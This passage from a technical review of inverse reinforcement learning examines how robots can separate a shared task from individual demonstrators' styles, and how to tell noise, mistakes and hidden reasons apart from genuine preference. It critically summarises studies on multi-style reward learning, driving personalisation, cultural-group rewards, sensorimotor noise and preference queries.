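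To check the task reward, the team altered nine recordings of successful returns so that they appeared to be misses. The average task reward fell from 1.476 to 1.284, so it responded to success. But the styles were strokes assigned to the students, who weren't asked which they preferred. The networks had one style reward per stroke and none per person, so personal differences in how the ten students moved counted as variation within a stroke.

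### Reusing styles the robot already knows

Training a new reward function and policy for every new demonstrator is slow. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) introduces FLAIR, which builds on MSRD and keeps a library of the styles it has learned. FLAIR first tries to reproduce each new demonstration with a mixture of policies from the library, and learns a new style only if the mixture fits poorly.

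FLAIR needed 77 per cent fewer practice episodes than AIRL, and 79 per cent fewer than MSRD, to match a demonstration equally well. These figures understate the difference because they exclude the three of ten AIRL policies and four of ten MSRD policies that did not reach FLAIR's level within 10,000 episodes.

In a larger test, FLAIR reduced 100 demonstrations to 17 styles on the pole task, 10 in Lunar Lander and 6 for a two-legged walker. This compression is useful, but five of the demonstrations came from original policies and the other 95 from random mixtures of those five, so the data suited a method that describes people as mixtures of styles.

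A mixture can also preserve lapses as part of a person's style. Suppose the library contains one policy that always takes the long route and one that always takes the short route across the rug. A mixture of 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second would fit the person who takes the long route 8 times in 10. The robot would then cross the rug on about 2 trips in 10, even if the person's own crossings were slips they regretted.

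### When the demonstrators are also unskilled

MSRD assumes that all demonstrators do the task nearly as well as possible, whatever their style. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) drops this assumption. Its method, REPRESENT, combines MSRD's separation of task from style with SSRR, which learns from poor demonstrations by measuring how added noise makes them worse.

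REPRESENT has three phases. The first two follow SSRR for each style separately: learning an initial reward function and policy, then fitting the S-shaped curve $\sigma_i(\eta)$ that relates performance to the amount of noise η. The third phase trains a shared task reward and all the style rewards together by minimising

$$L=\sum_i\big(\lambda_1L^{\text{fit}}_i+\lambda_2L^{\text{size}}_i+\lambda_3L^{\text{sep}}_i\big)$$

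The λs are weights, and the three parts are

$$L^{\text{fit}}_i=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_t\big(R_0+\tilde R_i\big)(s_t,a_t)-\sigma_i(\eta)\Big)^2\Big],\qquad L^{\text{size}}_i=\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde R_i\rVert_2,\qquad L^{\text{sep}}_i=\sum_m\big(e^{R_i(\tau_i)}-e^{R_i(\tau_m)}\big)^2$$

$L^{\text{fit}}$ makes the total reward of each run match the curve. $L^{\text{size}}$ keeps the style rewards small, as in MSRD. $L^{\text{sep}}$, which comes from FLAIR, is meant to push apart the reward that style $i$ gives to its own run $\tau_i$ and the reward it gives to another style's run $\tau_m$. Minimising the published formula would bring these two rewards together, so $\lambda_3$ presumably has to be negative.

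Xue and colleagues tested REPRESENT on three simulated robots, with two styles each. The demonstrators were programs whose training they had stopped early. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, REPRESENT's learned task reward had a correlation of 0.949 with the true reward, compared with 0.551 for MSRD, 0.578 for SSRR and 0.649 for D-REX. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the correlation was 0.929, compared with at most 0.821 for the other methods.

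The gap is much smaller when SSRR learns from one style at a time. Its correlations with the true task reward on Hopper then rise to 0.933 and 0.916, compared with 0.938 and 0.957 for REPRESENT's combined rewards. Most of the gap therefore came from mixing two styles without labels, and someone who knows the labels can avoid most of it by training on each style separately. Unlike SSRR trained this way, REPRESENT also learns a task reward that isn't tied to either style.

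Xue and colleagues then trained policies on the learned rewards and scored them by the true task reward. They also removed parts of the loss to find out what each one contributes. These are the results on Hopper:

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,198 | 1,588 | 1,393 (average) |
| REPRESENT | 1,316 | 2,893 | 1,692 |
| Without the size penalty | 1,090 | 2,269 | 1,785 |
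| Without the separation term | 1,214 | 2,000 | 1,633 |
| SSRR, one style at a time | 1,188 | 1,563 | – |

REPRESENT improved on the demonstrations in every column. Removing the size penalty made the task policy slightly better and both style policies worse, while removing the separation term made all three worse.

The second row also suggests that the split was incomplete. If $R_0$ contained everything that matters for the task, a policy trained on $R_0$ alone should do the task best, but the policy for style 2 scored 2,893 against its 1,692. On HalfCheetah, both style policies beat the task policy. Either some of the task ended up in the style rewards or reinforcement learning failed to make full use of $R_0$. The study can't show how well the method recovered the styles, because it compared the learned rewards only with the true task reward.

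Adding a third style on HalfCheetah reduced the task policy's score from 3,540 to 2,901, still more than twice the demonstrators' average.

The only human demonstrations came from the experimenters, who used a keyboard to move a kettle to a burner with a simulated robot arm. They pushed the kettle's body in one style and held its handle in the other. The score is minus the total distance between the kettle and its goal, so values closer to zero are better. REPRESENT improved the score from −122.9 to −121.9 in one style and from −174.5 to −169.2 in the other, gains of about 1 and 3 per cent. Dropping both styles and training a policy on the task reward alone raised the score to −106.5, a much larger gain than REPRESENT made in either style.

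### How a majority's taste becomes the task

In all these methods, what counts as the task depends on who gave the demonstrations. To see how, let $r_i$ be person $i$'s total dislike of the rug and $t$ the part that the method assigns to the task, which leaves $r_i-t$ as style. Suppose the method has already fitted every $r_i$ correctly and counts everyone equally. If it penalises the square of each style, the best $t$ satisfies

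$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-t)^2=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-t)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i$$

This is the mean, as in the IRLEED example. If it penalises the absolute value $\lvert r_i-t\rvert$ instead, raising $t$ by a small amount increases the penalty for each person below $t$ and reduces it by the same amount for each person above. The total is lowest when equal numbers of people are above and below $t$, which makes $t$ the median.

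In a different household, nine people might dislike crossing the rug as much as walking 4 steps, while the tenth doesn't mind it. In the task reward, crossing the rug is then as bad as 3.6 steps with the squared penalty and 4 with the absolute penalty. Either way, a robot that follows the task reward takes a detour of 3 extra steps, even when it carries a cup for a guest who has never mentioned the rug. But not all ten people want to avoid the rug, so avoiding it shouldn't be part of the shared task.

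MSRD uses the absolute penalty. Its weights $\alpha_i$ don't give the tenth person more influence, because $\alpha_i\lvert\tilde R_i\rvert$ equals $\lvert R_i-R_0\rvert$ for any positive weight. The choice of style labels has more effect on the inferred task, because MSRD counts styles instead of people. If the nine people share one label, there are only two styles, with dislikes of 4 and 0. Every value of $t$ between them then has the same penalty, whereas a squared penalty would give $t=2$.

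The derivation simplifies how these methods work. MSRD averages the penalty over the situations that each policy visits, so people who often cross the rug get more weight there. At β = 1, the tenth person crosses it on 95 per cent of trips and each of the others on 27 per cent. Weighting a squared penalty by these crossings lowers the task value from 3.6 to about 2.9, and the robot then takes the short route. Each person's total reward also changes during training, because the penalty on style pulls it towards the task reward, most strongly for people with few demonstrations.

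This doesn't harm the tenth person as long as the robot keeps both parts, because a task value of 3.6 and a style value of −3.6 add up to 0. It does harm them if an engineer removes the style part as error, or uses the task reward to judge how well people perform. Under the task reward, each of the tenth person's short trips is 0.6 or 1 step worse than the detour, even though they didn't need to take it.

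The split also depends on how common a mistake is. If all ten people wrongly believed that the rug was wet, avoiding it would count as part of the shared task, but if only one did, the detour would count as that person's style. As in IRLEED, the split doesn't show whether the person would stand by the behaviour. That takes other evidence, such as whether they change route after touching the rug and finding it dry.

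Even known labels may not separate styles correctly. Xue and colleagues assume that each demonstrator has one style, but someone might avoid the rug when carrying a full cup and cross it with an empty one. Chen and colleagues suggest combining MSRD with a method that infers the labels, such as grouping by EM.

### Driving styles

Some of the best data on personal style comes from driving, because many people can repeat the same task under the same conditions. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove four routes of about a kilometre, two of them eight times and the other two twice.

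The team described each drive with ten measurements, such as acceleration, and calculated how similar two sets of drives were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.941 for drives by the same person and 0.681 for drives by different people. The differences between drivers were therefore stable from drive to drive. Part of the gap comes from the choice of measurements, since the team selected those that varied most between people. Stable differences also don't prove that people prefer to drive differently, because someone who finds the simulator's pedals awkward would brake in the same odd way each time.

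To reproduce a person's style, Dong and colleagues start with a model trained on general driving data and adjust only the part that predicts the car's path. This resembles the split into task and style, except that the shared part comes from a separate dataset and not from what the 50 drivers had in common. In a comparison of methods for learning the style, IRL matched drivers least well:

| Method | Similarity to the driver |
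|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.6591 |
| Direct training on the style measurements | 0.6690 |
| Learning from preferences | 0.6796 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.6811 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 0.7055 |

The differences are small, and elsewhere Dong and colleagues report an average of 0.6800 for their own method, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The score also favours methods that copy behaviour, because it measures how similar the driving looks, not whether IRL better explained why people drove as they did. Still, these results give no reason to infer a reward function if the only goal is a car that drives like its owner.

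Personal data worked better than broad categories. Models trained on aggressive, normal or conservative driving had average similarities of 0.61 to 0.62, even though the researchers chose the closest category for each driver. The model without personal adjustment scored 0.67. When 50 people compared the personalised model with the unadjusted one, 76 per cent preferred the personalised version on one route and 72 per cent on another.

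*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces driving style to a single number for aggressiveness, which it learns by imitation instead of IRL. To avoid asking people to compare drives, it uses a rule that scores speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, also closeness to other vehicles and distance from the lane line. The rule gives the same score to a driver who enjoys following closely and one who misjudges distances. Users can correct such mistakes with a slider that sets how aggressively the car drives.

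### Averages for cultural groups

Other researchers have looked for styles that groups of people share. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked whether IRL could learn how altruistic different cultural groups are. They recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a version of Overcooked. Each player cooked onion soup beside a partner whose onions were further away. Players could pass the partner an onion, but this took time away from making their own soup. They didn't know that the partner was a program.

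In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues fitted one reward function to each group. Both gave a high value to putting onions in the player's own pot, which was the aim of the game. The value of the partner having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group, on a scale where having an onion oneself was worth 1.

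These averages do little to predict how much any one person will share. The standard deviations within the groups were 0.28 and 0.21, both more than twice the gap between the averages, and the reported test implies that group membership explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing. A robot that assumed the Latino average for a Latino user would often be wrong. It is also unclear how much of the gap is cultural, because 78 per cent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino participants, and the groups had different political leanings.

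The learned rewards transferred to new situations. In six new kitchen layouts, the agent trained on Latino participants always put a higher value on sharing, relative to cooking, than the one trained on White participants. It also gave more in a game about donating money. The researchers decided by hand that an onion in the pot corresponds to having money in that game. No people played the donation game, so the result shows that a reward function can carry over to a new task, but not that the participants would have behaved the same way.

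Their sharing also changed during the experiment. In the second round, everyone switched to the kitchen with the distant onions, and a randomly chosen half had a partner who helped them. When they returned to the easier kitchen in the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than in the first, while the others hardly changed. A reward function fitted to the first round therefore no longer described many of them by the third.

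## Telling noise from deliberate style

Someone who takes the long route around the rug 8 times in 10 may have crossed it the other two times by mistake or for a good reason. The Boltzmann rule fits both explanations equally well, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Mistakes or hidden reasons

In the econometric model that Rawat and Rust survey, the person never makes a mistake. The randomness represents reasons the observer can't see, such as a ringing phone or a sore foot, and σ (equal to 1/β) measures how much these reasons vary.

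Machine-learning researchers have interpreted the same formula in other ways. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, treated the randomness as error. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the person gets a bonus for varying their actions, though Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone would want one. They also cite a derivation by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which choices look random because learning about the options takes effort.

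A robot that wants to help needs to know which story is true. At β = 1, the long route is better for the person by 1.39 steps on average. If the two short trips were slips, a robot that always steered the person onto the long route would save them $0.2\times1.39\approx0.28$ steps per trip. If the person had hidden reasons, the freedom to choose each time is worth more to them than always taking the long route, by

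$$\ln\big(e^{1.39}+e^{0}\big)-1.39\approx 0.22$$

steps per trip. The logarithm is the average value of whichever route turns out better on the day, measured from the average value of the short route. The same robot would then cost the person 0.22 steps per trip.

Tasks with several stages can, in principle, separate error from hidden reasons. Rawat and Rust point out that Bayesian IRL calculates the value of an action as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step on. In the econometric model, the person expects new reasons to turn up later, so they value having more options. Two equally good routes are worth $\sigma\ln2$ more than one, or about 0.69 steps at β = 1. A person with hidden reasons would take a detour of up to that length to reach a spot where both routes are still open, while a person who only makes mistakes would gain nothing from it. But this test can't separate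 hidden reasons from a taste for variety, because those two models give exactly the same values.

Economists also have models of error. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) describes a subject, Bob, who has one fixed preference but sometimes picks the worse option by mistake. The probability of a mistake can differ between pairs of options. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) gives an example in which an observer mistakes inattention for taste. Everyone prefers option a to option b, but each option comes to mind only half the time. If the two come to mind independently, a quarter of people choose b because they never thought of a. A model that attributes all variation to taste can fit these choices perfectly, but it wrongly implies that some people prefer b.

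According to *Time will tell* (2018), we can't infer anything about preferences from choice frequencies without assuming how the noise is distributed. Suppose that, over ten days, the long route is better for a person by 1 step on eight days and worse by 10 steps on the other two. The person takes the long route on the eight days when it is better, but the short route is better on average by 1.2 steps. An observer who assumes Gumbel noise would wrongly conclude that the long route is better on average.

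*Time will tell* proposes recording how long people take to decide, since they usually decide faster when one option is much better. In this example, the short choices would be quick and the long ones hesitant. The paper gives a condition on response times that identifies a preference without assuming anything about the noise. A household robot could time pauses at the edge of the rug, but it would have to allow for other reasons to pause there, such as adjusting a walking frame.

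An observer who knows that all the variation in someone's choices reflects taste may still not learn which tastes occur together. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) describes this as a well-known difficulty with random-utility models. Suppose someone always prefers either of two indoor routes to either of two garden routes. Each pair has one sunny route, which the person favours over the other on half of all days. The person never takes a garden route when an indoor one is available, so the observer can't find out whether they favour the sunny indoor route and the sunny garden route on the same days.

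### Repetition

The simplest evidence against noise is more trips. If the person has a steady 80 per cent tendency to take the long route, the ten trips are more probable than under a coin toss by a factor of

$$\frac{0.8^{8}\times0.2^{2}}{0.5^{10}}\approx 6.9$$

If the person takes the long route on 32 of 40 trips, the factor is the fourth power of this, about 2,230.

These numbers overstate the evidence for a steady tendency a little, because the 80 per cent comes from the trips themselves. An observer who started by treating every tendency between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely would get factors of about 2.1 for ten trips and 349 for forty. Ten trips are therefore only weak evidence of any pattern, but forty are strong evidence.

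All the trips have to come from one person. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes two reasons data can look random: different people want different things, and the same person chooses differently when the same problem comes up again. If ten people make one trip each and eight take the long route, each of the ten may still choose the same route every time.

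Repetition also gives the observer a chance to find the hidden reasons. Suppose the two short trips were the only ones with an empty cup. The rule "long with a full cup, short with an empty one" predicts all ten trips exactly, making them 149 times more probable than a steady 80 per cent tendency does. But an unrelated circumstance that held on two of the ten trips would have a 1 in 45 chance of matching the short ones. A robot that checked 45 of these, such as whether the radio was on, should expect one false match, so it needs new trips to test any rule it finds.

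Repetition can rule out the coin toss, but it leaves the other four explanations standing.

### Changed circumstances

The table shows what each of the five explanations predicts after two simple changes:

| Explanation | Someone removes the rug | Someone tells the person that the rug is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the rug | Short route | Long route |
| Random choice | Each route about half the time | Each route about half the time |
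| False belief that the rug is wet | Short route | Short route, if the person believes it |
| Walking frame | Short route | Long route |
| Habit | Long route, at least at first | Long route, at least at first |

A single trip after such a change can be more informative than a thousand trips before it. If the robot tells the person that the rug is dry, then at β = 1 someone who dislikes the rug as much as walking 4.39 steps will still take the long route 80 per cent of the time. Someone who avoided the rug only because they thought it was wet will now take the long route about 5 per cent of the time. One more long trip therefore favours the dislike explanation by about 17 to one, and one short trip favours the false-belief explanation by nearly 5 to one.

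Together, the two changes distinguish every explanation except dislike of the rug and use of a walking frame, which predict the same behavior in both cases. To separate those two, somebody has to give the person another option, for instance by offering an arm to lean on. The frame user would then cross the rug, while the person who dislikes it would still go around.

Real people won't follow the table exactly. Some may doubt what the robot tells them, or take the remark as a request and cross the rug out of politeness. A habit may take weeks to fade, and until then it looks like a preference. Removing a rug may also make the floor colder or noisier. Telling someone a fact is less intrusive than rearranging their home, so it is the better test to try first.

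In some settings the goal is so clear that an observer can infer people's beliefs directly from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers used where players served to infer how likely the players thought each direction was to succeed, and attributed their poor choices to distorted beliefs. Household tasks rarely have a score like this. Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

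### Noise from the body and the senses

Some variation in demonstrations comes from noise in the muscles and senses. Researchers have found that more forceful movements are less accurate, and that people judge strong stimuli less precisely than weak ones. Inverse optimal control can include both effects in its model of the demonstrator.

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, describe a movement with two equations:

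$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+V\xi_t+\sum_i\epsilon^i_t\,C_iu_t,\qquad y_t=Hx_t+W\omega_t+\sum_i\delta^i_t\,D_ix_t$$

The state $x_t$ contains quantities such as the hand's position and speed, $u_t$ is the command to the muscles, and $y_t$ is the sensory feedback. The Greek letters are random numbers drawn anew at every step. The noise from ξ and ω has a fixed size, while the noise in the two sums is signal-dependent, meaning it grows with the command or the state. The other capital letters are matrices that describe the body and the task.

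The person wants to keep the expected cost low:

$$J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t x_t^{\top}Q_tx_t+u_t^{\top}R_tu_t\Big]$$

$Q_t$ penalises things like missing the target, and $R_t$ penalises effort. The person never sees the true state, so they act on an estimate of it, $\tilde x_t$, using the rule $u_t=-L_t\tilde x_t$, where the matrix $L_t$ sets how strongly they react.

A simpler example shows why the form of the noise matters. Suppose someone carrying a cup chooses a speed $u$, and gains from going faster. Effort costs $ru^2$. The cup sways by a random amount with standard deviation $cu$, and swaying costs $q$ times the variance, so the total cost is

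$$(r+qc^2)\,u^2$$

With $r=1$ and $q=100$, a perfectly steady person has a total of $u^2$. Someone with $c=0.2$ has a total of $5u^2$ and walks at a fifth of the speed. An observer who ignores the noise would conclude that the shakier person dislikes effort five times as much, even though both have the same preferences.

Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, show that the full model behaves in the same way. The strength of the person's reaction is

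$$L_t=\Big(R+B^{\top}Z^xB+\sum_iC_i^{\top}(Z^x+Z^e)C_i\Big)^{-1}B^{\top}Z^xA$$

where the $Z$ matrices describe the future cost of errors. The dislike of effort, $R$, and the muscle noise, $C_i$, appear in the same sum, so either can make the average movement more cautious. With noise of a fixed size only, the last part of the sum disappears and the average movement depends on the costs alone.

The scatter around the average movement helps to tell a shaky person from a lazy one, because only the shaky person's cup sways. Karg and colleagues therefore adjust the model's cost function and noise in turn until it reproduces both the average movement and its variance. They tested this only in simulation.

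### Recovering costs from noisy movements

Schultheis and colleagues take the noise as known and infer only the costs. The observer sees the movement but not the commands or sensations behind it. At every step, the algorithm therefore keeps an estimate of where the person thinks their hand is, predicts the next position from it, and corrects the estimate after seeing the actual position. Multiplying the probabilities of all these steps gives the probability of the whole movement:

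$$p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta)=p(x_1\mid\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\theta)$$

The algorithm then searches for the costs θ that make the recorded movements most probable.

They simulated an arm reaching for a target, with separate costs for effort, final speed and final acceleration. From 100 movements, the method recovered these costs with an average error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out signal-dependent noise raised the error to 1.766. With noise of a constant size, set to the true average, the error was 0.702. So the observer needs to know when the noise occurs as well as how noisy somebody is.

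Schultheis and colleagues used real recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Simulations with the inferred costs looked convincingly like the recordings, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so the good fit doesn't show that the inferred costs are correct. A test on eye movements used simulated data.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, extended the method to more complicated movements and inferred the noise along with the costs. They simulated 50 movements for each of 100 combinations of effort cost, final-speed cost, muscle noise and sensory noise. As a baseline, they used a version of maximum causal entropy IRL, which has no model of what the person can see. The table gives the median relative error, so 0.11 means that a typical estimate was 11 per cent off:

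| Simulated task | Straub and colleagues | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

Their last test comes closest to the question of style. Someone has to reach a target in a room with one light, and sees their own position less clearly the further they are from it:

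$$y_t=x_t+\sigma\,\lvert x_{t,1}-5\rvert\,w_t$$

The light is at horizontal position 5, $x_{t,1}$ is the person's horizontal position, $w_t$ is random, and σ sets how poor their sight is in the dark. The person may also like the light, in which case every time step spent away from it adds $c\,(x_{t,1}-5)^2$ to their costs. A person with poor sight walks to the light to find out where they are, then turns towards the target, and someone who likes the light may take a similar path.

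Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trips by someone with poor sight and no preference for the light. Their method recovered values close to the true ones for both. The baseline instead attributed the detour to a preference for the lit side of the room. It represented a sensory limit as a preference, much as the study of stroke patients had represented stiffness as a goal.

This is the clearest demonstration so far that a formal method can tell a need from a preference when both produce a similar detour. But it used only simulated people, and the method was given the form of their costs and noise in advance. Straub and colleagues warn that when many quantities are unknown, several answers may fit equally well. The approach is also better at explaining how someone moves along a route than which route they pick. For example, muscle noise can explain why the cup wobbles as the person carries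 it around the rug, but not why they go around the rug.

### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

The remaining option is to ask. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, argue that demonstrations contain a lot of information but are often inaccurate, while choices between two trajectories are accurate but contain little. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations for a rough estimate and comparisons to refine it:

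$$P(w\mid\text{data})\propto\exp\Big(\beta^D\sum_i w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)\Big)\prod_j\frac{\exp\big(\beta^R\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi_j^{+})\big)}{\exp\big(\beta^R\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi_j^{+})\big)+\exp\big(\beta^R\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi_j^{-})\big)}$$

Here $w$ is the vector of reward weights, and $\Phi(\xi)$ is the vector of feature totals for a trajectory $\xi$. The $\xi_i$ are demonstrations, and in comparison $j$ the person chose $\xi_j^+$ over $\xi_j^-$. Demonstrations and comparisons have separate inverse temperatures, so the robot can model a person who demonstrates clumsily as still comparing trajectories carefully.

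The first factor can mislead because it leaves out the alternatives to each demonstration. If the features are steps and rug crossings, a 7-step trip around the rug counts as evidence that the person likes taking steps but provides no direct evidence about the rug. The comparisons then have to correct this.

In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. On a robot arm that was hard to control, starting from three demonstrations gave worse results than starting from one, because poor demonstrations led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

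Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They used DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and ordinary Bayesian IRL, with five demonstrations. Significantly more people judged that the DemPref robot did the task better (p = 0.0201). In many cases the IRL robot made no attempt to reach the goal, because the reward it had learned put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. The participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, and each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate.

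Comparisons can also show when people don't want a machine to copy their style. Palan and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues, which found that people don't want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they do. Even an accurate analysis of their driving would not have shown this. Conversely, a person who wants the robot to cross the rug may still prefer to go around it themselves, so asking which route the robot should take can't establish why the person takes theirs.

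For the household, it may be most useful to ask about the two short trips. Someone who made a mistake will probably say they should have gone around, while someone who was in a hurry will defend the choice. If the person remembers the trips, asking separates error from hidden reasons more directly than any analysis of frequencies.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, aim the comparisons at features that the demonstrations covered poorly. Their robot sorts features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features the person handled consistently. For features that varied a lot, it discards what it learned and starts again with no assumptions about their weights. A language model picks out irrelevant features, and the robot assumes their weights are near zero. The robot then chooses the pair of trajectories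 whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most, and may tell the person which feature to attend to.

In simulated tasks, a robot arm earned 13.0 per cent more reward with the sorting than with a standard method after 5 questions, and 11.3 per cent more after 10. The largest single gain was 30.8 per cent. When the robot wrongly discarded a feature that the person had demonstrated well, it performed worse at first and needed several answers to recover.

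Telling people which feature to focus on helped at first but could hurt later. If the answers concern only the distance to a laptop, the robot learns a lot about that distance but nothing about how to weigh it against keeping the cup upright. In a study with 12 people, the sorting and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. But one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues had told everyone the objectives and given the robot a correct sorting, so the study tested how well people could convey goals they were given, not whether the robot could discover people's own goals.

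The sorting can also miss consistent mistakes, which matters for unusual people. The person who takes the long route 8 times in 10 varies enough that the robot might ask about the rug. If someone avoids the rug on every trip, the robot treats it as a feature they have taught well. It would never ask about the rug, even if the person avoids it only because they wrongly think it is wet.

### Answers that the question shapes

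People's answers depend on how they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of clips from a driving game with fixed rewards. In some pairs, one clip earned more points while the other showed better decisions. They tried to get people to judge by one standard or the other. Showing the relevant score worked well, as did training people beforehand. Changing only the wording had significant effects in some settings.

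Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend such steering to make people's answers match what an algorithm assumes, but it can also mislead someone trying to separate style from error. Suppose a person avoided the rug because they thought it was wet, and has since learned that it was dry. They could fairly say that the short route would have turned out better but that the long one was the right decision at the time. If the robot asks "Which trip was better?", they have to guess whether the question is about the outcome or the decision, so the robot should ask about each separately.

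The same paper cites evidence that people change their answers when they know the answers will train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have. An unusual person might do this more than most, recommending the usual route because they assume a robot should behave normally.

Honest answers can also differ from later choices. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023) distinguishes what people know when they answer from what they learn only when they decide. In the morning, nobody knows whether the phone will ring while they are carrying the tea. If the robot asks which route they will take, they can truthfully say "the long one" and still take the short one on two trips in ten. If the robot asks for a probability instead, they can say "about 80 per cent", and the robot has no reason to treat the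 short trips as mistakes.

### What survives all four kinds of evidence

Some behavior based on false beliefs can pass every test for deliberate style. Suppose the person avoids the rug because they wrongly think footsteps will ruin it within a year. They consistently take the long route, even after hearing that the rug is dry. They move normally and defend their choice when asked. Only someone who asks for the reason, and knows enough about rugs to correct it, will discover the mistake.

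It can be equally hard to separate a habit from a style, because the person may have had no opinion until the robot asked. Someone who has used a walking frame for years may now like the long route for its own sake, and say so, even though they first took it because of a physical limit. Whether to count that preference as their own depends on whether the observer respects what people want now or what they would have wanted without the limit, and more data can't settle that choice.

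Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since answers and reactions to news are also behaviour. A person who wanted the opposite of everything they chose would also give the opposite of every honest answer, and the four kinds of evidence would all support the same wrong reward function. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that people who know the facts and feel no pressure mostly say and do what they want. This assumption is weaker than Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β, and it doesn't require the person to resemble anyone else.
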